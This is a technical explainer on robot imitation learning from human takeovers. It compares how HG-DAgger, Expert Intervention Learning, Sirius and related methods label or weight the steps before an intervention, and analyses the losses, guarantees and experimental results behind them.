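# Labelling a fixed window of steps before a human takeover as bad

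## What a takeover is and what it may say about the steps before it

Learning from interventions is a way of training robots in which a person supervises the robot at work, takes control when its behaviour looks wrong, and hands control back once the trouble is over. The recordings become training data for the next version of the robot's controller. The person's actions show what the robot should have done. Since 2020, some methods have also used the timing of the takeover. They mark a fixed number of the robot's steps just before the takeover as bad, and train the robot to avoid or ignore them. The reasoning is that people take over because something has gone wrong, so the last thing the robot did was probably part of it. How often that is true depends on how quickly people react and how often they step in before anything has gone wrong.

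### Copying a person, and how the errors grow

A robot controller runs in a loop. At every step it takes in a state, which is the description of the situation available to it, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. The state might be camera images and joint positions for an arm, or speed, heading and distance to the lane edges for a car. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and "the learner" here means the policy in training. A step may last a twentieth of a second or much longer, depending on the system.

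The simplest way to get a policy from a person is behavioural cloning. The person does the task while a computer records each state s and the action a that the person chose. Supervised learning then fits a policy π to these pairs, for instance by minimising the average of ‖π(s) − a‖². The learner never acts for itself during this process, so the recordings cover only the states that a competent person reaches. If a learner that is driving drifts a little towards the kerb, it reaches a state that the person never visited, chooses worse actions there, and drifts further.

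Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Over a task of T steps, its chance of making any mistake is at most Tε, but after the first mistake it may get every remaining step wrong, so the expected number of mistakes can reach the order of T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others.

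*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can avoid this quadratic growth. With a logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert and one policy shared across all steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system's dynamics are stable.

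### From labelling every state to taking the wheel

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as the remedy. The learner runs, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state it visits, including those its own mistakes lead to. A new learner is then trained on these pairs and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. Because the learner now trains on states it reaches itself, the bound on its extra loss over the expert improves to about uTε, where ε is now the best achievable error on those states and u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. Where an expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

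Labelling every state in a run with an action is a lot of work for a human expert. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task at 20 steps a second produces 600 states to label per run, and the person has to estimate an action for each without carrying it out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a person whose commands move the car only some of the time, or not at all, loses the normal feedback from steering and may steer differently as a result.

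HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) does not label the steps before a takeover. The learner drives until the expert sees it enter an unsafe part of the state space. The expert then takes sole control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the learner. Kelly and colleagues express this with a gate g, which equals 1 when the state is outside a "permitted set" and 0 when it is inside. The executed action is g times the expert's action plus (1 − g) times the learner's, and only the steps with g = 1 enter the training set. The permitted set consists of whatever states the expert judges to be safe, and is not written down.

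The HG-DAgger experiments used a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every policy was first trained by behavioural cloning on 10,000 labels, then received roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. According to a footnote, HG-DAgger does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger. A slow reaction in HG-DAgger is mainly a safety problem, because the training set contains only what the person did. If a method also uses the timing of the takeover to label steps, a late or early reaction distorts those labels.

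A person always starts a takeover in this sense. In some other systems, the robot asks for help. *Physical AI* (2026) summarises ThriftyDAgger as a method in which the robot does this in states that are unfamiliar or look likely to end in failure. The timing of such a request reflects the robot's estimates, not a human's judgement of the steps before it.

HG-DAgger is still in use. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used it to prepare the starting policies for fleets of up to 96 robots.

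### What the log contains

Picture a car that makes 10 decisions a second, with a person ready at the wheel. The learner drives from step 0. At step 115 the person takes over, steers the car back to the middle of the lane, and lets go at step 140. The log of this drive has a state and an action for every step, plus a flag for who was in control:

| Steps | In control | Action in the log |
|---|---|---|
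| 0–114 | Learner | The learner's |
| 115–139 | Person | The person's |
| 140 onwards | Learner | The learner's |

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system for robot arms that keep learning after deployment. Sirius stores a flag showing whether the learner or a person controlled each step, and Mandlekar and colleagues record a yes-or-no version. The takeover is the step at which the flag changes from learner to person, and the log doesn't record why the person took over.

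The steps after the person returns control also need some care. *RaC* (2025) collected data in a simulated task both by ending the episode when the person returned control and by letting the robot continue. Adding data improved performance more when the episode ended at that point. The proposed explanation is that the person and the policy together produced the later states, so the robot would not reach them alone. Steps 0–114 do not have this problem, because the robot reached those states by itself.

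### Why the learner's own steps are tempting

HG-DAgger discards those 115 steps. When a robot mostly works, the learner's steps make up most of the log, and collecting them takes only the person's attention. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that leaving them out is also harmful, because a policy retrained without its own earlier steps can change its behaviour considerably and make new mistakes in new places. In *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) make the more basic objection that a learner that copies only rescues may become very good at getting out of trouble but have no incentive to stay out of it. EIL therefore also treats the steps that the person let pass as signs of acceptable behaviour, and the steps just before a takeover as signs of unacceptable behaviour.

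Training a learner on its own steps pulls the new policy towards the old one, because the old policy chose the recorded actions. Mandlekar and colleagues want this effect because it limits sudden changes, but it also slows the correction of mistakes. If the car has been edging towards the kerb since step 100, steps 100 to 114 give the learner fifteen examples of edging towards the kerb, which conflict with the person's correction at step 115 in nearly the same state.

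Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Liu and colleagues give the steps before each takeover a weight of zero in training. When they treated those steps as ordinary robot steps instead, performance fell in both of their simulated tasks. Plain cloning of the whole log also did poorly, which they attribute to the policy copying bad behaviour. This is decent evidence that the steps before a takeover are, as a group, worse than the robot's other steps, but much weaker evidence about any particular step, because the comparison removed or restored the whole group at once and each task had a single human operator, whose habits may not be typical.

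Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who train large vision-language-action models on robot runs, warn in *HELP* that unedited runs can teach a model avoidable failures, while discarding every imperfect run wastes useful recoveries. So the practical problem is deciding which steps to drop.

### Error onset and lag

Deciding that requires a quantity that the log does not record. The **error onset** is the first step at which the robot's behaviour is bad or, if the person stepped in first, the first step at which it would have become bad. The **lag** is the takeover step minus the error onset. A **reactive takeover** comes after the robot has begun to err, so its lag is positive. An **anticipatory takeover** comes before the error because the person expects one, so its lag is zero or negative.

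Fixed-window methods mark the ℓ learner steps immediately before the takeover as bad, where ℓ is a chosen window length. The window may include acceptable steps, called **wrongly blamed steps**, or leave out bad steps, called **missed steps**, which then pass as acceptable.

In the car example, suppose the error onset is step 100, when the car begins to leave its lane (or would have, with nobody at the wheel), and ℓ is 15, which is 1.5 seconds at 10 decisions a second. Whether the labels are right then depends on when the person acts.

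| Takeover at step | Lag | Steps marked bad | Correctly blamed | Wrongly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15 | 100–114 | 15 | 0 |
| 108 | 8 | 93–107 | 8 | 7 |
| 95 | −5 | 80–94 | 0 | 15 |

If the driver takes over at step 115, the window covers exactly the bad steps. A quicker driver who takes over at step 108 is a better supervisor by ordinary standards but produces worse labels, because steps 93 to 99 are labelled bad although they were fine. If a driver sees the drift coming and takes over at step 95, all fifteen labels are wrong. Moving the window would not help, because this log contains no bad learner steps.

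More generally, for a lag L between 0 and ℓ, the method wrongly labels ℓ − L steps as bad. If the takeover comes before the onset, it wrongly labels all ℓ steps as bad. When L is larger than ℓ, the window misses the first L − ℓ bad steps. For example, if a sleepy driver takes over at step 120, steps 100 to 104 stay in the training set as good driving. These counts assume that every step between the onset and the takeover is bad. Cases where the car wobbles out of its lane and briefly corrects itself would need a finer count.

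The flags alone look the same for all three drives, with a run of learner steps followed by a run of human ones. *Learning from Fleet Experience* makes a similar point about whole episodes, where the label "failed" does not show precisely when the failure began. A takeover narrows the search by supplying a time, but inferring the onset from that time still requires an assumption about the person who took over.

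Papers differ on when the human takes over. Kelly and colleagues describe a reactive takeover, in which the expert acts after the learner has entered an unsafe region. In Sirius, the operator intervenes when the robot "has performed or will perform" badly, an instruction that also covers anticipatory takeovers. Liu and colleagues distrust the steps before a takeover because the robot has already made mistakes or behaved poorly by then, but this reasoning applies only to reactive takeovers.

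*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models a person who decides whether to step in by predicting what the robot is about to do, before seeing its next action. In the paper's example, a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to stop it, but less likely to do so if the jar is plastic. The robot's steps up to that point could be identical in both cases, so a method that judges steps by whether a takeover follows would mark them bad when the jar is glass and acceptable when it is plastic.

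The onset may also be more gradual than step 100 suggests, since Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that takeovers tend to follow a stretch of stalled progress rather than a single bad action.

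## How Expert Intervention Learning labels the steps before a takeover

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). The data don't record when an error began, so EIL assumes that the supervisor behaves very regularly. The 2021 paper by Spencer and colleagues keeps the same labels and losses, and adds an experiment and an appendix with proofs and a counterexample.

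### A region that is good enough

In the model, the person has in mind a region G of "good enough" state-action pairs. While the learner stays inside G, the person leaves it alone, even when they would have chosen a different action. When the learner leaves G, the person immediately takes over and steers it back. Because G contains pairs, the same position on the road can be good enough with one steering angle and unacceptable with another. The permitted set in HG-DAgger contained only states. A later method, *ReIL* (2022), makes the same assumption as Expert Intervention Learning.

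This sets a lower target than matching the expert. Spencer and colleagues reason that a policy that is optimal everywhere requires asking the expert everywhere, whereas a policy that merely avoids takeovers requires only the boundary between good enough and bad. They treat each takeover as the end of the learner's episode, which keeps the states that the learner reached apart from those that the person reached. They then look for the policy π that minimises

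(share of π's own steps that fall outside G) + λ × (share of recovery states in which π would act differently from the person),

where λ is a constant that sets how much the copying of recoveries counts. Both shares are averages over the states that π itself brings about, as in DAgger.

Taken literally, the model justifies labelling at most the last step before a takeover as bad. If the person takes over the moment the learner leaves G, the lag is zero, and every earlier learner step was inside G. EIL still labels a longer stretch as bad, on the grounds that by the time of a takeover the learner "has clearly failed". This makes more sense if the person needs time to react. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) explain EIL's bad states by this delay in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. The labels therefore assume a positive lag,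 which the formal model leaves out.

### Three overlapping sets of labels

EIL splits each episode into the learner's run, up to the takeover, and the person's recovery. Two parameters, αL and αE, set which steps count as bad. The last fraction αL of the learner's run counts as bad, and everything before it counts as good enough. The first fraction αE of the recovery can also count as bad, because the robot may still be in a place where it should not be. Every recovery step, including any that count as bad, goes into a third set of actions to copy.

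In the car example from the previous section, the learner drove for 115 steps and the person for 25. A 15-step window gives αL = 15/115, or about 0.13. With αE = 0.2, the labels are as follows.

| Steps | In control | Good enough | Bad | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Learner | Yes | | |
| 100–114 | Learner | | Yes | |
| 115–119 | Person | | Yes | Yes |
| 120–139 | Person | | | Yes |

The two labels on steps 115 to 119 are compatible, because the car is still too close to the kerb but the person's steering is the right response to that position.

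Writing αL as a fraction is odd because it makes the window grow with the length of the run. The same 0.13 would label 52 steps bad in a 400-step drive, although people presumably don't react more slowly because the robot has been driving well for longer. In the experiments, Spencer and colleagues instead set αL so that the last 15 learner steps were labelled bad, matching how many steps the car's controller planned ahead. The window is then in effect fixed and αL varies with the length of the run, so it is 0.25 when the learner drove for 60 steps and 0.5 when it drove for 30. They set αE to 0, which they found worked well with a skilled driver.

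The definitions also have no separate case for a run that ends without a takeover. Taken literally, they would mark the end of a faultless drive as bad. The stated reason for the bad label is that a takeover reveals a failure, so the sensible reading is that a run without a takeover is good enough throughout.

Schwager and colleagues borrowed the idea of correcting the stretch before a takeover, but made its length half that of the intervention. Their system adjusts the speed of a car's cruise control on a familiar route. If a driver presses a pedal between metre 100 and metre 140, the algorithm extends the driver's speed profile back to metre 80. The extension is capped at three seconds so that a long intervention doesn't overwrite the speeds for too much of the road before it. They did not adopt EIL's training method, partly because it works well only when the person intervenes consistently,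 which they did not expect of ordinary drivers.

### Turning labels into a cost

The labels train a function Q(s, a), which gives a cost to each action a in each state s. The policy simply picks the cheapest action. In reinforcement learning, a function of this kind usually estimates the total future cost of an action, and its values at successive steps have to agree with each other. EIL drops that requirement. Q is only a score, and the labels put three constraints on it, using a threshold B:

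- for a good-enough step, Q(s, a) ≤ B;
- for a bad step, Q(s, a) > B;
- for a step to copy, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

The value of B does not matter much, because adding a constant to Q has the same effect as moving the threshold. Spencer and colleagues used B = 0.

Counting violated constraints gives an objective that is hard to minimise, so they replace each count with a hinge loss, which is zero when the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation:

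- good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B);
- bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a));
- copy: the sum over all actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)).

The losses for good-enough and bad steps together form the "bounds loss", which uses only the timing of the takeover. The copying loss uses the person's actions. The total loss is the bounds loss plus λ times the copying loss, with λ set to 1 in the experiments.

To see the losses at work, suppose that the car can go left, straight or right, that the kerb is on the right, and that B = 0 and λ = 1. The current Q gives these costs for four logged steps:

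| Step and logged action | Label | Cost under the current Q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, straight | Good enough | −0.5 | 0 |
| 70, straight | Good enough | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 110, right | Bad | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 120, left (person) | Copy | Left 0.2, straight −0.1, right 0.5 | 0.3 |

At step 120, the cost of going left is 0.3 higher than the cost of going straight, which adds 0.3 to the loss. It is lower than the cost of going right, so that comparison adds nothing. The total loss is 1.0. Training will lower the cost of going straight at step 70, raise the cost of going right at step 110, and lower the cost of going left relative to going straight at step 120.

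Behavioural cloning would train the learner to go straight at step 40 because the robot did. EIL's good-enough label only requires the cost of going straight to stay below the threshold, so the learner may switch to another action if it has a lower cost. Retraining on the robot's own steps therefore reinforces the old policy less than it would with cloning.

Raising the cost of going right at step 110 also does not show whether left or straight would be better, and right could still have the lowest cost if the other two cost even more. The label changes behaviour only through what the steps have in common. If Q depends on the distance to the kerb, then raising the cost of one step near the kerb also raises the cost of other actions that lead there. The same thing happens when a step is wrongly labelled bad. The loss at step 110 is 0.4 whether the car was drifting or the driver was just nervous,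 and if the driver was just nervous, training raises the cost of acceptable driving in similar places.

### A perfect score for a policy with no preferences

The losses as printed have a gap, because they are all zero when Q equals B for every state and action. The loss on a good-enough step is then max(0, B − B) = 0, and the loss on a bad step is also 0. Every term of the copying loss is 0 too, since all actions tie. In the car experiments, Q was a weighted sum of features and B was 0, so setting all the weights to zero gives zero loss on any log. The resulting policy has no basis for choosing one action over another.

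The original constraints rule this out because they require a bad step's cost to be strictly greater than B and the cost of the person's action to be strictly less than that of its alternatives. The hinge losses don't enforce these strict inequalities, since they are zero when the two sides are equal.

With B = 0 and a weighted sum, halving all the weights also halves the total loss. So unless some nonzero set of weights has zero loss, the optimiser can always reduce the loss by shrinking the weights, and the exact minimum is the useless all-zero solution. Contradictory labels make this outcome more likely, and wrongly blamed steps can create them, because the same ordinary driving can be labelled good enough in one run and bad in another.

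The standard remedy is a margin. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, describes maximum margin planning, in which the demonstrated trajectory must score better than the alternatives by a certain amount. The method also uses a regulariser, a term that penalises large weights. In EIL, a margin m would change the loss on bad steps to max(0, B + m − Q), so a tie between Q and B would give a loss of m instead of zero.

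Neither version of the EIL paper mentions a margin, a regulariser or a fixed size for the weights. Spencer and colleagues do start every method from the same "very bad" weights and one full example trajectory, and the algorithm returns the weights from whichever round does best on validation data. These choices may keep the weights away from zero in practice, but they don't change where the minimum is. The policy depends only on how Q ranks the actions, so shrinking the weights without reaching zero leaves the driving unchanged, and an optimiser that stops early could still return useful weights. The cars did learn to drive, so either training ended before the weights reached zero, or the code contained a term that is missing from the printed equations.

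### The training loop and what its guarantee covers

In each round, EIL runs the current learner until the person takes over or the run ends, and records any recovery. It then adds the labelled steps to the three datasets and refits Q to everything collected since the first round.

Refitting to all past data in this way is called Follow-the-Leader, and Ross and colleagues had already used it to analyse DAgger. The analysis compares the learners with the single fixed set of weights that would have done best in hindsight. Suppose three successive learners have losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, each measured on the states that learner reached. Their average loss is 0.3. If the best fixed weights would have averaged 0.2 over the same rounds, the average regret is 0.1. A method is "no-regret" if its average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

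By the EIL theorem, at least one learner has an expected loss of at most ε + γ, where ε is the average loss of the best fixed weights (0.2 in the example) and γ is the average regret (0.1). This holds because the best learner's loss cannot exceed the learners' average loss, which is at most ε + γ by the definition of regret. As in DAgger, the expected loss is over the states that the learner itself reaches.

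The same argument works for the bounds loss alone. Spencer and colleagues conclude that a learner could in principle train only on a record of when someone pressed an emergency stop.

However, the theorem concerns the loss on the labels that the algorithm assigned. It holds for any loss function, so it would also hold for a window of 5 or 50 steps. When the driver takes over at step 95, before the drift begins, a learner that fits all fifteen wrong labels perfectly satisfies the theorem but learns something false. Showing that the labels are right would require evidence about the lag, which the theorem does not involve.

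A low loss also does not guarantee good driving. In the DAgger analysis, Ross and colleagues turn a bound on the training loss into a bound on task performance by requiring that the training loss is never smaller than the number of mistakes. EIL's hinge losses do not meet this requirement, because a bad step with a cost of exactly B is a mistake with a loss of zero. Setting all weights to zero also makes ε 0, so the resulting useless policy satisfies the guarantee as well as any other.

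The no-regret property needs conditions that the printed losses do not clearly meet. Spencer and colleagues state the fast rate for Follow-the-Leader, with regret shrinking roughly as 1/N over N rounds, for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, but hinge losses consist of straight pieces. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives an example in which Follow-the-Leader fails on straight losses. A learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 each round. The loss is x/2 in the first round, and then alternates between −x and x. From the second round on, the learner picks whichever number would have done best in the earlier rounds. That number switches between −1 and 1 and gives a loss of 1 every round, while staying at 0 would have given a loss of 0.

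This is a worst case, and successive rounds of driving by similar learners are unlikely to alternate this way. The usual fix is a regulariser, which Ross and colleagues used in their experiments with a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros*. But EIL would also need a margin, because with a regulariser alone, all-zero weights would be the only minimum. Spencer and colleagues also mention online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each round and can achieve no regret without strong convexity.

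A smaller issue is the assumption, in a footnote, that Q is convex in its weights. This is not enough to make max(0, B − Q) convex. The expression is convex if Q is linear in its weights, as it was in the car experiments.

### Learning to recover without learning to avoid trouble

HG-DAgger corresponds to EIL without the bounds loss, so Spencer and colleagues object that it gives the learner no incentive to avoid situations that lead to a takeover.

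Their counterexample has two decision points, s₀ and s₁, with a choice of left or right at each. Going left at s₀ leads to s₁, which the expert considers not good enough, so the expert takes over there and demonstrates going left. Going right at s₀ avoids s₁. With a penalty of 1 for each bad state and each wrongly copied action, the four possible policies compare as follows.

| At s₀ | At s₁ | Penalty for bad states | Penalty for copying errors |
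|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger minimises only the last column, where three policies tie at zero. One of them goes left at s₀ and needs a takeover on every run. EIL also counts the bad states, so its policy goes right at s₀.

The argument is valid, but it omits part of how HG-DAgger was meant to work. Kelly and colleagues start with a policy cloned from ordinary expert driving, and describe the recoveries as teaching the learner to stabilise itself around those demonstrated paths. An expert demonstrating the whole task would go right at s₀, and that example would break the tie. The counterexample therefore applies mainly when there are few initial demonstrations, or when the learner drifts into states the demonstrations don't cover.

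It also assumes that the penalties for bad states are correct. It shows that knowing which states are bad is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a fixed window before the takeover identifies them.

### The simulated car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on MuSHR, a platform with a 1/10-scale car and a matching simulator. The car uses lidar, a laser distance sensor, to find its position on a premade map. At each step the controller compares 64 motion primitives, which are ready-made paths 15 steps, or about 3 metres, long. Q scores each path by features averaged along its length: whether it crosses a boundary, how sharply it curves, how far it is from obstacles and from a rough reference path, and a constant. The controller carries out the first command of the path with the lowest score and then chooses again.

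The full task was to drive laps of a rectangular track, but training took place separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. Each run lasted 50 to 70 steps, so a 15-step window covered between a fifth and a third of a run. The comparison methods were behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger.

In simulation, the expert was a copy of the same controller with hand-tuned weights. The experiments measured how much worse the learner's actions were than the expert's, according to the expert's cost function. EIL did best in both the hallway and the turn, whether one counts all the steps driven or only those the expert supplied. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the same total number of steps, but needed fewer from the expert.

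This test was favourable because the learner and the expert used the same features and the same form of cost function. The literal model of the supervisor also applied, because the simulated expert scored every action of the learner and took over when the score passed a threshold. Nearly all of the 15 steps in each window were therefore good enough by the expert's standard, but EIL marked them as bad.

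There are at least two possible explanations for why EIL still won. The scores cover the next 15 steps, so the cost probably rises as a takeover approaches, and marking those steps as bad may have taught the learner to keep a safety margin. Alternatively, most of the benefit may have come from the good-enough labels on the rest of the run. Testing a version of EIL with only one half of the bounds loss would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

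### The real car

For the real car, a human driver took over to avoid collisions and jerky steering. A program matched the driver's commands to the most similar of the 64 paths so that the learner could copy them. The driver was told to be as consistent as possible. In a later simulation with an inconsistent expert, EIL's performance plateaued.

The main results come from the right turn. They are the number of samples (steps) each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions, and the quality of its driving after 24 rounds of 70 steps. Jerkiness measures how fast the steering angle changes.

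| Method | Samples from the person | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

Behavioural cloning never learned to avoid collisions, even though the person drove throughout. Its low jerkiness is therefore not much of an achievement.

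HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner than EIL. EIL needed twice as many samples in total (16 rounds of 70 steps, compared with 8) and about 40% more from the person. HG-DAgger also ended up keeping slightly further from obstacles. EIL drove more smoothly, with jerkiness 38% lower and fairly close to the human driver's. Spencer and colleagues say that the tests on the real car confirm the simulation result, in which EIL needed the fewest samples, but on the real car HG-DAgger needed fewer than EIL.

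The paper's explanation for the difference in smoothness is plausible. HG-DAgger trained mostly on recoveries, which involve abrupt steering, and the resulting policy weaved. EIL also trained on the learner's own driving, with its smoother stretches labelled acceptable and its swerves towards the wall labelled bad.

The two versions of the paper describe this result differently. In 2020, Spencer and colleagues concluded that learning only from recoveries "can harm performance". In 2021, they wrote of a "clear performance boost" from using the timing of takeovers. The figures in the table are the same in both versions, and the earlier wording seems to fit them better. The table gives a single value per entry, with no error bars, and doesn't show how much the results would vary with another driver or another round of training.

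According to the abstract, a few hundred samples amount to about one minute of expert control. That is roughly 5 steps a second, so the 15-step window would last about 3 seconds.

The comparison with HG-DAgger is limited evidence on whether steps before a takeover deserve blame, because EIL adds both good-enough labels on most of the learner's run and bad labels on its last 15 steps. The smoother driving could come mainly from the good-enough labels, and the bad labels might contribute little or even do some harm. Korkmaz and Bıyık object more generally that EIL and related methods don't model why the expert chooses not to step in. EIL treats 100 steps without a takeover as approval of all 100, although the driver may have been slow, distracted or willing to wait and see.

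## What different learners do with the steps marked bad

In Expert Intervention Learning, a bad label pushes the cost of the logged action above a threshold. Other methods mark much the same steps but leave them out of training, give them a negative reward, or lower the probability that the learner repeats the action. Any of these can help if the label is right. If it is wrong, leaving the step out wastes an example, while penalising it teaches the learner to avoid an action that was fine.

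### How Sirius weights its data

Sirius takes the cautious option and ignores the steps in the window. It starts with a policy cloned from a small set of human demonstrations. The robot then works under supervision while a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and it switches to the new policy in the next round. Training uses weighted behavioural cloning, which minimises the average of −w · log π(a | s) over the logged steps, where w is the weight of each step. Setting w to 1 for every step gives ordinary cloning, and setting it to 0 for a step removes that step from training.

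A step's weight depends only on its class: demonstration, robot, takeover, or the window before a takeover. The weight is P\*/P, where P is the class's share of the data and P\* is its target share of the training. Liu and colleagues set the target share to one half for takeover steps and zero for window steps. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps get what remains. With 10,000 samples, the weights might be as follows.

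| Class | Samples | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Robot | 6,500 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Takeover | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Window | 500 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

One takeover step therefore counts about eleven times as much as one ordinary robot step. Takeover steps get this extra weight because they are scarce and come from situations the robot can't handle. When Liu and colleagues varied the takeover share in simulation, performance peaked at one half. They suggest that a lower share underuses the corrections and a higher one makes the training data too uniform.

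The rule sets the target for robot steps at one half minus the share of demonstrations, which is negative if demonstrations make up more than half of the data. That could happen early on, before the robot has done much work, and the rule then needs a floor at zero.

The figure of one half comes from Mandlekar and colleagues, whose intervention weighted regression (IWR) draws equal-sized batches from takeover steps and from everything else. IWR treats everything else as a single class, so in the example every demonstration, robot and window step would get a weight of 0.56. Sirius differs mainly by raising the weight of demonstrations from 0.56 to 1 and cutting the weight of window steps from 0.56 to 0.

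### What the Sirius experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks with a Franka Emika Panda arm, which the operator controlled with a 3D mouse. In one simulated task, the robot had to fit a square nut over a column (Nut Assembly). In the other, it had to insert a hook into a small hole and hang a wrench on it (Tool Hang). The real robot had to place two gears on their shafts in one task, and open a drawer, put a coffee pod in a holder and close the drawer in the other. Each experiment ran for three rounds, and a round ended when the number of takeover steps reached a third of the number of demonstration steps.

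After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The share of steps that needed a person also fell further than with IWR. The simulation results are averaged over three training runs, with 100 trials for each policy tested. The real-robot results come from one training run and 32 trials per method, so each success rate has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points.

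The comparison with IWR doesn't isolate the effect of the window. Sirius also treats demonstrations differently, and each method collected its own data, so a better policy in one round led to better data in the next. The earlier comparison, in which performance dropped when window steps were treated as ordinary robot steps, is more informative because it used only first-round data. Those data came from the initial cloned policy and so did not favour any weighting scheme. Performance also fell when Liu and colleagues removed the special weight for demonstrations or for takeovers.

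In the 10,000-sample example, treating the window as robot data would be a small change. The robot class would grow to 7,000 samples but keep its 30% share of the training weight, so each sample would have a weight of 0.43. The 500 window steps would then supply about 2% of the total weight. If 2% is enough to cause a visible drop, those steps must be much worse than average. The window's real share was probably larger, though, because the first policy needs the most help.

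### What a wrong label costs when the learner ignores the step

Suppose a learner has driven straight through a narrow gap 100 times without trouble, but a nervous driver took over shortly after 40 of those steps, so they are marked bad. If the 40 steps have a weight of zero, the learner trains on the other 60 and learns almost the same thing as it would from all 100. A learner that penalises the 40 steps has 60 examples in favour of driving straight and 40 against it in the same place. It may start to brake or swerve, although driving straight was correct every time.

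The memory experiments in Sirius suggest that discarding some robot data does little harm, evidently because much of what a robot records when nobody needs to step in is redundant. By the third round, the log held more than 3,000 runs of Nut Assembly and more than 1,600 of Tool Hang. Liu and colleagues capped it at 500 runs, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first. The resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on everything, and training converged twice as fast.

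However, the steps in the window are a biased sample of the robot's data. They come from runs with takeovers, which are the runs this strategy keeps, and they cluster around places that people find worrying. If the driver took over before the gap in all 100 runs, a weight of zero would remove every robot step on the approach. The learner would then depend on the demonstrations and on what it could infer from similar places. The missing data could matter, but Sirius still wouldn't have taught the learner that driving straight was wrong.

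### Discarding the start of the takeover

An operator's first actions after a takeover can also be poor examples, because they may hesitate or make abrupt adjustments. *Learning from Fleet Experience* filters these actions out when it uses HG-DAgger to prepare its starting policies. Its policy outputs "chunks" of 30 consecutive actions, which last about one second. A recorded chunk can enter the training set only if a person supplied every action in it. The system also discards chunks that start in the first few steps of each takeover.

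For example, a takeover of 60 steps has 31 possible starting points for a chunk of 30 actions. If the filter discards the first 10 starting points, 21 remain, and the person's first 10 actions never serve as targets. A takeover that lasts less than a second contributes nothing unless it runs to the end of the episode.

EIL's optional bad label on these steps applies to the robot's position, and EIL still copies the person's actions there. The fleet system treats the actions themselves as unreliable. Both approaches could be right about the same takeover, since a driver who grabs the wheel near the kerb may steer in the right direction but far too sharply. An overcautious filter, like a weight of zero, only wastes data, but takeover data is harder to collect than other data.

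### Overwriting the steps

The cruise control that Schwager and colleagues tested stores a speed for every point on the route, rather than a policy that could be retrained. A pedal press changes the stored speeds. The algorithm stretches the driver's speed profile backwards, as described earlier, adjusts its start to avoid a jump, averages it with the old speeds and smooths the result. It averages them because drivers tend to overreact. If the system drives at 70 km/h and the driver prefers 80, the stored speed rises to about 75 after one lap and, if the driver presses the pedal again, to 77.5 after the next.

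In the study, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5 km country road in a simulator with a moving platform, first with the ordinary cruise control and then with the adaptive version. The table shows how the average ratings and the share of driving time with an intervention changed.

| Measure | Ordinary version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
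| Satisfaction with the speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Time with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

This is good evidence that a car can learn something useful from takeovers, though everyone drove the ordinary version first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. It is much weaker evidence for changing the steps before a takeover, because no group drove a version that didn't stretch corrections backwards. The largest drop was also in changes to the set speed, which the algorithm mostly copies as the driver made them, without stretching them backwards.

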